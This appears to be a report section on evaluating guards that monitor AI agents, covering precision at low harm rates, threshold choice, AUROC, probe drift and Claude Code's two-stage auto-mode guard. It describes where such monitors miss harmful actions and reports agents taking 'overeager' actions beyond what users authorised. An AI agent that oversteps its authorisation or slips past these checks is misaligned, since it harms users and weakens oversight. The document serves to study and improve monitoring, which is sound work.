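One way to report a guard's errors is to assume a rate of harmful cases, state it, and give the guard's precision at that rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for guards that have to predict unethical behaviour. It contains 1,000 paired ethical and unethical trajectories from five fields, including academia, law and cybersecurity, and both trajectories in a pair pursue the same surface task. The guard is given only the steps before the first openly unethical one, each of which looks defensible alone, and has to predict whether the run will turn out to be unethical. In one example, an admissions officer publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which faculty, all to prepare to favour chosen candidates.

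Half the cases in the set are harmful, so flagging every case gives an F1 of 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, the smallest model in the comparison, scores 0.667 in all five fields, so it probably flagged every case.

The researchers then recalculated precision for a harm rate of 8 percent:

precision at π = πR / (πR + (1 − π)f)

The 8 percent is the share of requests that are malicious in records of people using chatbots. The paper uses it as the closest available proxy for the rate at which models misbehave. The results for seven models are below.

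| Model | F1 on the balanced set | False-negative rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.139 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.308 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.268 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.318 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.627 | 0.445 | 0.828 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.588 | 0.523 | 0.878 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 0.621 | 0.896 |

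Gemma3-27B has the highest F1, but about two in three of its alarms would be false if 8 percent of runs were unethical. GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower F1 and no false alarms, and its F1 would be higher than Gemma's at that rate. However, it misses three in ten unethical runs. The researchers call a monitor informative if it misses at most 25 percent of unethical runs and has a precision of at least 70 percent. No model in the table meets both conditions, though Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct comes close, missing 26.8 percent. The researchers chose both thresholds themselves, which weakens the conclusion that no model is informative.

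The breakdown by field shows that a few false alarms can lower precision a lot. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers left out of the ranking because it had written the trajectories, has a precision of 0.930 on the academic runs and 0.536 on the politics runs. Its false-positive rates, calculated from precision and recall, are 0.5 percent on the academic runs, or one ethical run in 200, and 5.5 percent on the politics runs.

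Few papers on agent guards include a calculation like this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacks or anomalies in agents' records. In the test sets with both harmful and harmless cases, the harmful share ranged from 16 to 86 percent, and no evaluation varied it. The audit may have missed some work because it did not follow a formal search protocol.

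Abbasi and colleagues also trained detectors and calculated their precision if 2 percent of runs were attacks. A simple statistical model based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved would have a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. With the same error rates, precision on a balanced set would be 0.80 (calculated for this report). Changing only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless runs that are easy to mistake for attacks, moved precision at the 2 percent attack rate between 0.039 and 0.117. A reader who knows the harm rate but not what kind of harmless runs were used to measure the false-positive rate f could therefore misjudge precision by a factor of three.

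### Balanced sets and what they can measure

Benchmark builders could argue that they need balanced sets to measure recall. If one run in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 runs contains about ten harmful ones. A guard that catches nine of them would have a measured recall of 0.90, but it could easily have caught eight or ten by chance. At that rate, collecting 108 harmful runs, the number of rogue runs in the held-out StepShield set, would require labelling about 108,000 runs.

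The reply is right about recall. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, point out that recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class, so the ratio between the classes doesn't affect them. Researchers can therefore collect as many harmful cases as they like and still estimate R soundly, provided those cases resemble the harmful ones in deployment. The same goes for f and the benign cases. Precision and F1 do depend on the ratio, so their values on the balanced set won't carry over to a deployment where the ratio is different.

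There is a simple correction for readers who have the counts. Siblini and colleagues multiply the number of false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the harm rate in the test set and π₀ is the rate of interest, and then calculate precision and F1 as usual. To move the StepShield judge from 50 percent to 1 percent, each false alarm counts 99 times. Its six false alarms become 594, set against 103 correct ones, for a precision of 0.15. Siblini and colleagues checked the method on a dataset of card payments in which 0.17 percent were fraudulent. They discarded cases at random until the set had the desired ratio, repeated this up to 1,000 times, and got averages very close to the formula. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) applies the same correction to F1 in a study of language models' internal features.

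Correcting for the share of harmful cases can also lower F1. In the BraveGuard results, the best guard had an F1 of 0.949 on the runs driven by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93 percent of which were harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 on a balanced set would be 0.84 (calculated).

Siblini and colleagues note that F1's dependence on π is desirable in some applications because it reflects part of how hard the task is on a given dataset. An F1 calculated at the deployment's own harm rate is informative for that reason.

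The correction assumes, as Abbasi and colleagues state, that a change in the harm rate doesn't alter the distribution of the guard's scores within each class. This assumption can fail in real deployments, for instance if their benign traffic differs from the benchmark's. A balanced set can also be too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough for low harm rates. Six false alarms in 108 clean runs are consistent with a true false-positive rate of about 2.6 to 11.6 percent (a 95 percent Wilson interval calculated from those counts). If recall stays at 0.954, that range puts precision between 0.89 and 0.97 on a balanced set, but between 0.08 and 0.27 at a harm rate of 1 percent.

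A better plan is to measure recall and the false-positive rate on separate data, using harmful cases from any available source and a large sample of benign cases from the guard's real traffic. Anthropic measured the guard in its coding agent this way and published a recall (R) of 0.83 and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.004. With those rates, the formula gives an F1 of 0.91 when 50 percent of cases are harmful, 0.75 at 1 percent and 0.28 at 0.1 percent. Developers rarely know the harm rate well enough to tell which of these scores applies.

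*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against impersonation and similar fraud, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of attack rates and measuring the false-positive rate on the deployment's own benign traffic. In its hypothetical example, a defence stops 90 percent of attacks and interferes with only one benign interaction in a thousand, but its precision is only 47.4 percent when one interaction in a thousand is an attack. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, among which attacks should be more common. Anthropic's system similarly lets read-only operations pass without consulting the guard. This raises the harm rate among the actions the guard sees, but those actions are also harder to judge than the ones filtered out, so the false-positive rate must be measured on them too.

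## How the choice of threshold changes F1

Many guards give each action a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and flag the action if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The recall and false-positive rate at a given threshold are the guard's operating point, and each operating point has its own F1. A published F1 describes a guard at only one threshold. The developers may have chosen that threshold carefully, tuned it to maximise F1, or not chosen it at all.

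### Ten scored actions

The ten actions below are invented, and four of them are harmful. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's score, so the guard flags that action and every action above it.

| Score | Action | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.91 | harmful | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
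| 0.84 | benign | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.72 | harmful | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | benign | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.41 | benign | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.38 | harmful | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 0.20 | benign | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.11 | benign | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.04 | benign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

F1 ranges from 0.40 to 0.75, although the guard is the same in every row. Thresholds of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.20 all give an F1 of 0.67. At 0.91 the guard misses half the harmful actions and stops no benign ones, while at 0.20 it catches all the harmful actions but also stops four of the six benign ones.

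A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the guard flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Random scores give a diagonal line on average. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same thresholds. It ends where the guard flags everything, so its final precision equals the harm rate, which is 0.40 here.

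The area under each curve summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The four harmful and six benign actions form 24 pairs, and the harmful action scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages the precision in the rows where a harmful action appears (1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.57), which also happens to give 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5 and an AUPRC close to the harm rate.

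### Scores from a guard that answers in words

Many recent guards are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" without giving a score. But a language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B on prompts from Taiwanese users and used the probability of the first token of its answer, which is the verdict, to calculate a score. The score is that probability if the verdict is "unsafe" and one minus that probability if it is "safe", so a "safe" with a probability of 0.7 scores 0.3. A guard that writes whichever of the two words is more likely therefore has a threshold of 0.5.

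Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on 665 prompts, a fifth of them harmful. At the default threshold, it has an F1 of 0.965 and a false-positive rate of 0.002, which works out to one false alarm in 532 benign prompts. They also trained two versions on balanced data, which had F1 scores of 0.962 and 0.956 and raised five and nine false alarms, respectively. The three F1 scores differ by less than 0.01, but the highest false-positive rate is nine times the lowest. The two balanced versions have nearly the same AUPRC, 0.950 and 0.952, so they seem to rank prompts about equally well and to differ mainly in where the default threshold falls.

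Qwen3Guard has a middle verdict, "controversial", so a user who sees only its text output can choose between two thresholds by counting that verdict as safe or as harmful. When Chu and colleagues counted it as harmful, Qwen3Guard's F1 rose and its false-positive rate tripled to 3.9 percent.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared this with using token probabilities in *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study of text classifiers. They switched off reasoning in the reasoning model QwQ-32B and asked it for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 1 percent of safe texts, the model caught 30.6 percent of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0 percent using stated confidence. With stated confidence, it caught no unsafe texts on five of the nine safety tests.

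The two kinds of score rank the texts similarly, so the likely cause is that the model outputs only a few distinct numbers. Suppose its highest score is 95, and it gives that score to 3 percent of the safe texts. Any threshold low enough to flag something then flags at least 3 percent of the safe texts, so a false-positive rate of 1 percent is impossible.

### The threshold that maximises F1

Zachary Lipton and colleagues proved in 2014 that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is equal to half of that F1. Scores are calibrated when they match real frequencies, so that, for example, 30 percent of the cases with a score of 0.3 are harmful.

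F1 equals 2TP / (harmful cases + flagged cases), where TP is the number of harmful cases the guard flags. Flagging one more case with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. F1 therefore rises if 2p is greater than the current F1 and falls if it is smaller. To maximize F1, the guard should keep flagging cases until p drops to F/2, where F is the best F1 it can reach.

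F can't exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 0.5. A guard whose best F1 is 0.90 reaches it at a threshold of 0.45, and one whose best F1 is 0.50 reaches it at 0.25. The rule fails if the scores are not calibrated. For the ten invented actions, the rule gives 0.375, but the best F1 needs a threshold above 0.55. Those scores are too high overall, since they add up to 5.1 expected harmful actions and only four are harmful.

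The rule also implies a view about costs. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, flagging a case pays off when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A. The break-even point is where M / A = (1 − p) / p. Putting in p = F/2 gives:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (2 − F) / F

| Best F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.7 |
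| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 7 |

A developer who tunes a guard to maximise F1 adopts one of these ratios without choosing it. The ratio depends on how well the guard performs on the test set, not on what the agent can delete or whom it can interrupt. It also changes with the mix of cases. Adding harmless runs to a test set lowers the best F1, so maximising F1 then gives each miss more weight relative to a false alarm. A developer who can state how harmful each kind of error is could set the threshold from that directly.

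A miss lowers F1 more than a false alarm does, even though the formula gives them the same weight, because a miss removes a true positive as well as adding one to FP + FN. In the invented matrix of 1,000 actions, where F1 is 0.766, one more false alarm lowers it by 0.0033, and turning one caught case into a miss lowers it by 0.0053. The second loss is 1.6 times the first, which matches the formula.

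*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows this trade-off in a commercial guard called Jev. Cognetti and Krishnamachari put Jev in front of a small language model and sent in 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones written to sound dangerous, such as a question about the best way to choke an opponent in judo. In the figures below, a prompt counts as flagged if Jev blocked it or the language model refused it. The F1 column is calculated.

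| Threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17 of 720 | 27 of 250 | 0.970 |
| 0.765 | 33 of 720 | 10 of 250 | 0.970 |

The two settings have the same F1. Moving to the higher threshold lets through 16 more harmful prompts and flags 17 fewer harmless ones. That ratio, 17/16, matches the 1.06 that the formula gives at an F1 of 0.97. Most operators would still prefer one setting to the other. An operator worried about instructions for violence would probably choose the lower threshold, and one running a homework helper might choose the higher.

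### How a reported threshold can mislead

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their thresholds on their evaluation prompts and call the resulting optimal values exploratory. They also tested a setup with three thresholds, in which Jev lets low-scoring prompts through, blocks high-scoring ones and checks the model's answer to the rest. Trying every combination in steps of 0.01 raised macro-F1 from 0.935 to 0.951. With so many combinations, the best score is partly due to chance, and that part of the gain won't carry over to new prompts.

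To test tuned thresholds on new prompts, they chose the thresholds using 60 percent of the prompts, allowing refusals on at most 10 percent of the harmless ones, and applied them to the rest. On those, the guard setup refused 14 percent of the harmless prompts, and the extra check on answers no longer helped. Only 100 of the held-out prompts were harmless, so the difference between 14 refusals and the expected 10 could be chance. Still, this is their only tuned result from prompts not used for tuning.

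If a paper tunes the threshold of its own guard but leaves other guards at their defaults, part of the gap in F1 comes from the tuning. For example, QwQ-32B had a low F1 on ATBench because it flagged very little. A lower threshold might have raised that score a lot or hardly at all, and we can't tell which from one operating point.

A threshold can also be based on very few benign cases. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested guards on instructions to a kitchen robot. The task, such as turning on the stove, stayed the same while the stated reason for it changed. One version only implied the harm, another stated it as a fact (the cat sits on the stovetop and will burn her paws), and in a third the user announced it as the goal.

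They first set each guard's threshold to flag 1 percent of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. Because chat prompts may be a poor guide to robot instructions, they set the thresholds again on 71 benign robot instructions, allowing each guard to flag one, for a nominal false-positive rate of 1.4 percent. But if the highest-scoring of 71 random cases sets the threshold, the true rate could easily be anywhere from nearly zero to 5 percent. With 10,000 prompts and a 1 percent target, the range is about 0.8 to 1.2 percent (both are calculated 95 percent ranges).

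This uncertainty also affects the results. With one of the 71 instructions flagged, Qwen3Guard let through 85 percent of the runs in which the instruction stated the harm as a fact, and with two flagged, it let through 19 percent. Karne and Balaji give the first figure a 95 percent interval of 5 to 98 percent, so a reader can conclude almost nothing from it about the guard at that setting.

More benign cases would narrow such an interval, but they also have to resemble what the guard will see in use. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied DonkeyRail, a guard meant to detect planted instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. It flags an agent's email if the wording overlaps too much with messages the agent has retrieved. Xiao set a threshold at which the guard flagged none of 192 legitimate replies. On 192 new replies written from different templates, it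 flagged 15 when one language model wrote them and 69 when another did. Moving to this stricter threshold also cut the number of working attacks caught from 11 of 19 to one.

A well-measured threshold can become wrong when the software beneath the guard changes. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for such probes to flag 1 percent of benign prompts. They then replaced the language model with a newer version, leaving the probe and its threshold unchanged, for 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

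The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The probe's recall also rose, from 0.396 to 0.791, because the update raised the scores of both harmful and benign prompts. The F1 figures below are calculated from these rates.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 at a harm rate of 50% | F1 at a harm rate of 1% |
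|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.396 | 1.01% | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| After the update | 0.791 | 15.12% | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The update would seem to greatly improve the probe if measured by F1 on a balanced test set, but it makes the probe nearly useless when 1 percent of actions are harmful.

Most of the large changes came from replacing a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. Developers rarely make that swap in a working guard. Eight of the updates started from a model that already followed instructions, and only two of those changed the false-positive rate by more than a factor of two. In one of the two, an update from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value and recall halved, so a developer can't assume that drift always makes a guard flag more. To correct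 the drift, Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. This required no new labels and brought the average false-positive rate back to within 4 percent of its target in the nine combinations where they tried it.

A published false-positive rate can be wrong even when the threshold is fine. Xiao recalculated the results for 21 published versions of DonkeyRail. One version, which used a single measure of word overlap, had a reported rate of 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5, but counting the flagged cases gave 23 of 1,500, or 0.015. The original code had estimated the rate by drawing a straight line between neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve, whereas a guard's verdicts change only when the threshold passes an action's score. In the table of ten actions, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the six benign actions, as 0.55 does, for a rate of 0.33. A straight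 line between the rows for 0.55 and 0.41 would give 0.39.

The error is largest for a guard with very few distinct scores. The DonkeyRail version with a reported false-positive rate of 50 percent has only two, because it makes a single yes-or-no split. The rate jumps from 1.5 percent to 100 percent between those scores, and a straight line between the two rates gives about 50 percent at the threshold of 0.5. Counting the false positives instead changed the rate in 19 of the 21 versions, though in one the change was only from 2.16 percent to 1.93 percent.

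### Reasoning and strict false-positive limits

Several recent guards are language models that write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Chegini and colleagues tested how this affects recall when few false alarms are allowed. They ran the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks, spotting unsafe text and spotting answers that a source document doesn't support. In both modes, they used the probability of the verdict token as the score. They compared accuracy at the default threshold with recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent.

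The clearest result comes from a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. Its accuracy was 80.6 percent with reasoning, about four points higher than without. At the default threshold with reasoning, it caught 76.9 percent of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3 percent of the safe ones. With the false-positive rate held to 1 percent, recall fell to 13.8 percent with reasoning and 40.0 percent without.

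The cause appears to be overconfidence. As the model reasons, its probability moves towards 0 or 1, even when its answer is wrong. In one example, the probability it gave that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 percent. To keep false alarms below 1 percent, the threshold must be above nearly all of these confident mistakes, and it then misses most of the correct detections too, because their scores are no higher. Without reasoning, mistakes tend to get middling scores, so a stricter threshold can remove them.

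Karne and Balaji had a similar problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reasons about a written policy. Its scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1. At that threshold, some verdicts changed from one run to the next. Under one policy, verdicts differed across three runs for 11 of the 51 instructions in which the user announced a harmful goal.

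The fine-tuned model is an extreme case, however. Chegini and colleagues also tested five standard models on unsafe text without fine-tuning them. Reasoning lowered recall at the 1 percent limit for all five, by 2 to 18 points. It also didn't always improve accuracy. Without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B had an accuracy of 77.7 percent with reasoning and 80.0 percent without it.

The other task also has a clear exception. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at the 1 percent false-positive limit from 26.6 to 70.6 percent. The model flagged only 2.4 percent of the correct answers at its default threshold, so the threshold didn't have to be set above many confident mistakes. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall further, to 79.2 percent. On unsafe text, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain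 also helped, but didn't close the gap.

None of these tests involved an agent's actions. Judging an action often means comparing it with what the user authorised, so reasoning may help more there than it does in detecting toxic sentences. But the study shows that a gain in accuracy at the default threshold is a poor guide to recall at a strict false-positive limit. A developer who adds reasoning to an action guard should measure both.

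### Area under a curve or recall at a fixed rate

AUROC and AUPRC don't depend on a single threshold, so they are useful while a guard is still in development, or when the published versions of two guards have very different default thresholds. Chu and colleagues reported that fine-tuning raised their guard's AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970, which showed that it had improved how the guard ranks prompts and not just moved its threshold.

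Unlike AUPRC, AUROC doesn't depend on the harm rate, because it compares one harmful case with one benign case at a time. If each benign action in the invented table appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the AUPRC would fall to 0.59. AUPRC scores from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, as F1 scores are. Jev's AUPRC of 0.997 on its 970 prompts is less impressive than it looks, because 74 percent of the prompts are harmful, so random scores would get about 0.74.

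AUROC has a different weakness, which matters more for guards that block actions. It weights all false-positive rates equally, so the range below 1 percent contributes at most 0.01 to the score. A guard that caught no unsafe actions at false-positive rates below 1 percent, and all of them at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.99. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B detected unsafe text with almost the same AUROC with reasoning (0.882) as without it (0.879), but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, its recall was 24.1 percent with reasoning and 36.1 percent without. The strict mode of Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the robot instructions with implied harm, but it flagged only 10 percent of them at the threshold set on 71 benign instructions.

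AUROC also doesn't reveal drift. In the worst case Shire and Kim found, the false-positive rate rose fifteenfold while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. AUROC measures only how the scores are ranked, so an update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids most of these problems. It describes an operating point that someone might use, and it doesn't depend on the harm rate. Chegini and colleagues recount that privacy researchers adopted it after finding that attacks with good average accuracy could fail to identify anyone at a realistic threshold. For a guard that interrupts an agent's work, it is the most informative of the three measures.

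Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is also the easiest measure to get wrong with a small test set, since 1 percent of 71 benign cases is less than one case. The chosen rate also needs a reason, because a guard that flags 1 percent of benign tool calls will stop an agent about once in every hundred harmless steps, which may be far too often. Researchers commonly find the threshold on the test cases themselves, so the reported recall applies in practice only if a developer could find the same threshold without seeing those cases. It is safer to set the threshold on one sample of benign actions, keep it fixed, and report both recall and the false-positive rate on separate test cases. If DonkeyRail's developers had promised a false-positive rate below 2 percent based on the first 192 replies, the rate on the second 192 would have been 8 percent with one model and 36 percent with the other.

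## Why papers report false-positive rates beside F1

F1 doesn't show how much ordinary work a guard stops, so papers also report the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the guard flags. Another reason to report this rate is that it doesn't change with the proportion of actions that are harmful. It can't replace F1, because a guard that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. It also depends on which harmless actions the testers picked. Published rates for the guard in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run from 0.4 to 34.8 percent, and much of that range comes from the choice of cases.

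### What a false alarm costs

Chu and colleagues, who work at a telecom company's research laboratory, built TWGuard, the chat guard for Taiwanese users. They report the false-positive rate because, in their experience of running guards in the field, false positives can substantially worsen the user experience and raise maintenance costs. They give no figures for either effect, but it led them to call Qwen3Guard's stricter mode less practical for deployments that need few false alarms, even though it had the better F1.

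When a guard watches an agent, a false alarm interrupts a whole task. In *Shall We Approve?*, a study of guards for coding agents, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that frequent approval prompts slow development and cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Usage data from Claude Code fit that description. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do say no when a question seems worth reading.

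A permission prompt for every command works like a guard that flags every action and leaves a person to decide which ones are safe. Many users respond by turning the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. False alarms therefore reduce safety as well as waste time, because a guard catches nothing once annoyed users disable it.

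The harm from one false alarm also depends on what the system does next. Claude Code's guard returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way. Anthropic says this makes false positives "survivable", with each one requiring a single retry. An isolated false alarm therefore delays the agent by a few seconds. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running with no user interface, the system ends the process instead, so three false alarms in a row can end an overnight job.

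### What the rate adds to F1

F1 leaves out true negatives, so it doesn't show how often a guard will stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. The false-positive rate measures this, and a reader who also has the recall can calculate F1 for any proportion of harmful actions. A guard that flags everything can get a high F1, but its false-positive rate will be 100%. The false-positive rate isn't enough by itself, because a guard that flags nothing gets a perfect 0%.

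Some guards in published results flag nothing. Wu and colleagues tested guards on 102 dangerous tasks in which the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to remove build leftovers and recompile. The agent proposes the usual cleaning command, which deletes only the leftovers in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" in its own file. Each dangerous task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code behind the command.

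Qwen3Guard blocked no commands at all, so its false-positive rate on the safe twins was zero. Wu and colleagues note this and leave the figure out of their ranking. CARE, a rule-based checker that passes unclear cases to a language model, blocked 2.0 percent of the twins. That rate would look excellent on its own, but 69.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, compared with 71.6 percent with no guard.

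A less extreme case comes from *GuardianAgentBench*, a benchmark of 580 agent scenarios. Its guardrail has a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent and recovers 19.9 percent of the agents' failures. That beats the defences based on written instructions to the agent, but four failures in five remain. (The failures include ordinary mistakes such as not calling a required tool, so 19.9 percent is not a recall for harmful actions.)

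*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,512 risk cases, about a fifth of which spread the attack over several turns of conversation. In a preliminary defence study, existing guard models offered limited mitigation. The researchers say they tested whole runs because each step can look like an ordinary request. A guard that misses such runs for that reason would probably also have few false positives, since it accepts whatever looks ordinary.

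### Ordinary traffic and benign look-alikes

The false-positive rate depends heavily on which benign cases the testers use, as StepShield's two sets of clean runs showed. Testers can sample ordinary traffic, which is mostly routine, or build look-alikes, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. The safe twins are the hardest kind of look-alike, because a guard that reads only the request and the command gets identical input for both members of a pair.

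Wu and colleagues used the twins to find out what information a guard needs. They gave one language model the user's task, the dialogue so far and the proposed command, and asked it to allow or block the command. They then repeated the test with extra information. In one version, the model predicted the command's effects from the code. In another, called Caper, the system ran the command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the model a short report of what happened.

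| What the model had to go on | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Ranked by harm alone, the model that predicted effects comes first. It also blocked more than three in five harmless tasks. The version with observed effects let slightly more harm through and blocked one twin out of 102. (The true rate could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 5.3 percent, by a 95 percent Wilson interval calculated from those counts.)

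The twins are a good test of whether a guard can tell a harmful action from the most similar harmless one. But the 61.8 percent doesn't predict how often the model would interrupt a programmer, because every twin asks the agent to run a project tool whose effects the command text doesn't show, and a normal day's work also includes many plainly harmless commands.

Ma and colleagues use benign cases that fall somewhere between twins and ordinary traffic. They wrote 742 benign tasks in areas such as file management and system administration, each with a setting in which a particular risk could arise but doesn't, and altered those tasks to make the risk cases. A guard would probably have a higher false-positive rate on these benign tasks than on random traffic, because each one is close to something dangerous.

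Testers can also make the benign cases too easy without meaning to. Chu and colleagues started with 21,012 different prompts that users had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot. They used automatic toxicity scores to select 930 for people to label, and the labellers judged 882 of those safe. But the benign prompts in the final dataset came from the low-scoring prompts, which excluded these 882. If the unlabelled prompts were all safe, the 882 make up about 4 percent of the chatbot's safe prompts. If TWGuard flagged one in ten of them, including them would add about 0.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate, which Chu and colleagues report as 0.2 percent (this report's calculation).

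False alarms also cluster by topic. Of the 21 that Qwen3Guard raised in its stricter mode, 18 concerned politics. In one case, the guard flagged a request to play Taiwan's president and write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which the annotators considered normal civic discussion. The same guard would have had a lower false-positive rate on a test set with fewer political questions.

A published rate is therefore an average over the benign cases in the test:

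false-positive rate = (share of look-alikes × rate on look-alikes) + (share of other benign cases × rate on those)

Suppose one benign action in a hundred looks like a harmful one, and a guard flags 30 percent of these look-alikes and 0.1 percent of other benign actions. Its false-positive rate is then about 0.4 percent on ordinary traffic and 30 percent on a test made only of look-alikes. A developer would want to know both rates, since the look-alikes are probably the actions where users most need the agent to do a risky but authorised job.

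### Two stages in Claude Code's auto mode

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of those questions with a guard. Anthropic made auto mode the default on three subscription plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The guard's error rates now affect far more people than those of a research prototype.

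The guard is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the published tests, that works in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the action. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the output is no, the action runs. If the output is yes, the model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding, and the system blocks the action only if this second check also favors blocking. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower check seldom runs.

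Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together, on the 10,000 employee tool calls and 52 real dangerous actions mentioned earlier, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go. The 52 dangerous actions were "overeager", meaning the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False-positive rate, real calls | Missed, real overeager actions | Missed, synthetic actions |
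|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes about 95 percent of the filter's false alarms. It also overturns about 11 percent of the filter's correct alarms on the real overeager actions and 4 percent on the synthetic ones (calculated from the table). It can't catch actions the filter missed, because it runs only on what the filter flags.

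These figures differ a lot in precision. A miss rate of 17 percent on 52 cases means about nine misses, and the 95 percent Wilson interval for nine out of 52 runs from 9 to 30 percent. The false-positive rate of 0.4 percent means about 40 of 10,000 calls, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percent. (The filter's 6.6 percent isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, since three would be 5.8 percent and four 7.7. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but the post doesn't explain it.)

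The real set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Employees denied some of these actions at the time, and others were discovered later. The set lacks overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a guard to catch too.

The post doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and project edits that auto mode allows without running the guard. If they do, the false-positive rate among the calls the guard screens is higher than 0.4 percent.

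Anthropic also tried a version of the guard that read the tool calls without the user's messages. It missed the fewest overeager actions of any version, so Anthropic would have picked it if it had compared misses alone. The company rejected it because it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

### How the harm rate reverses the ranking

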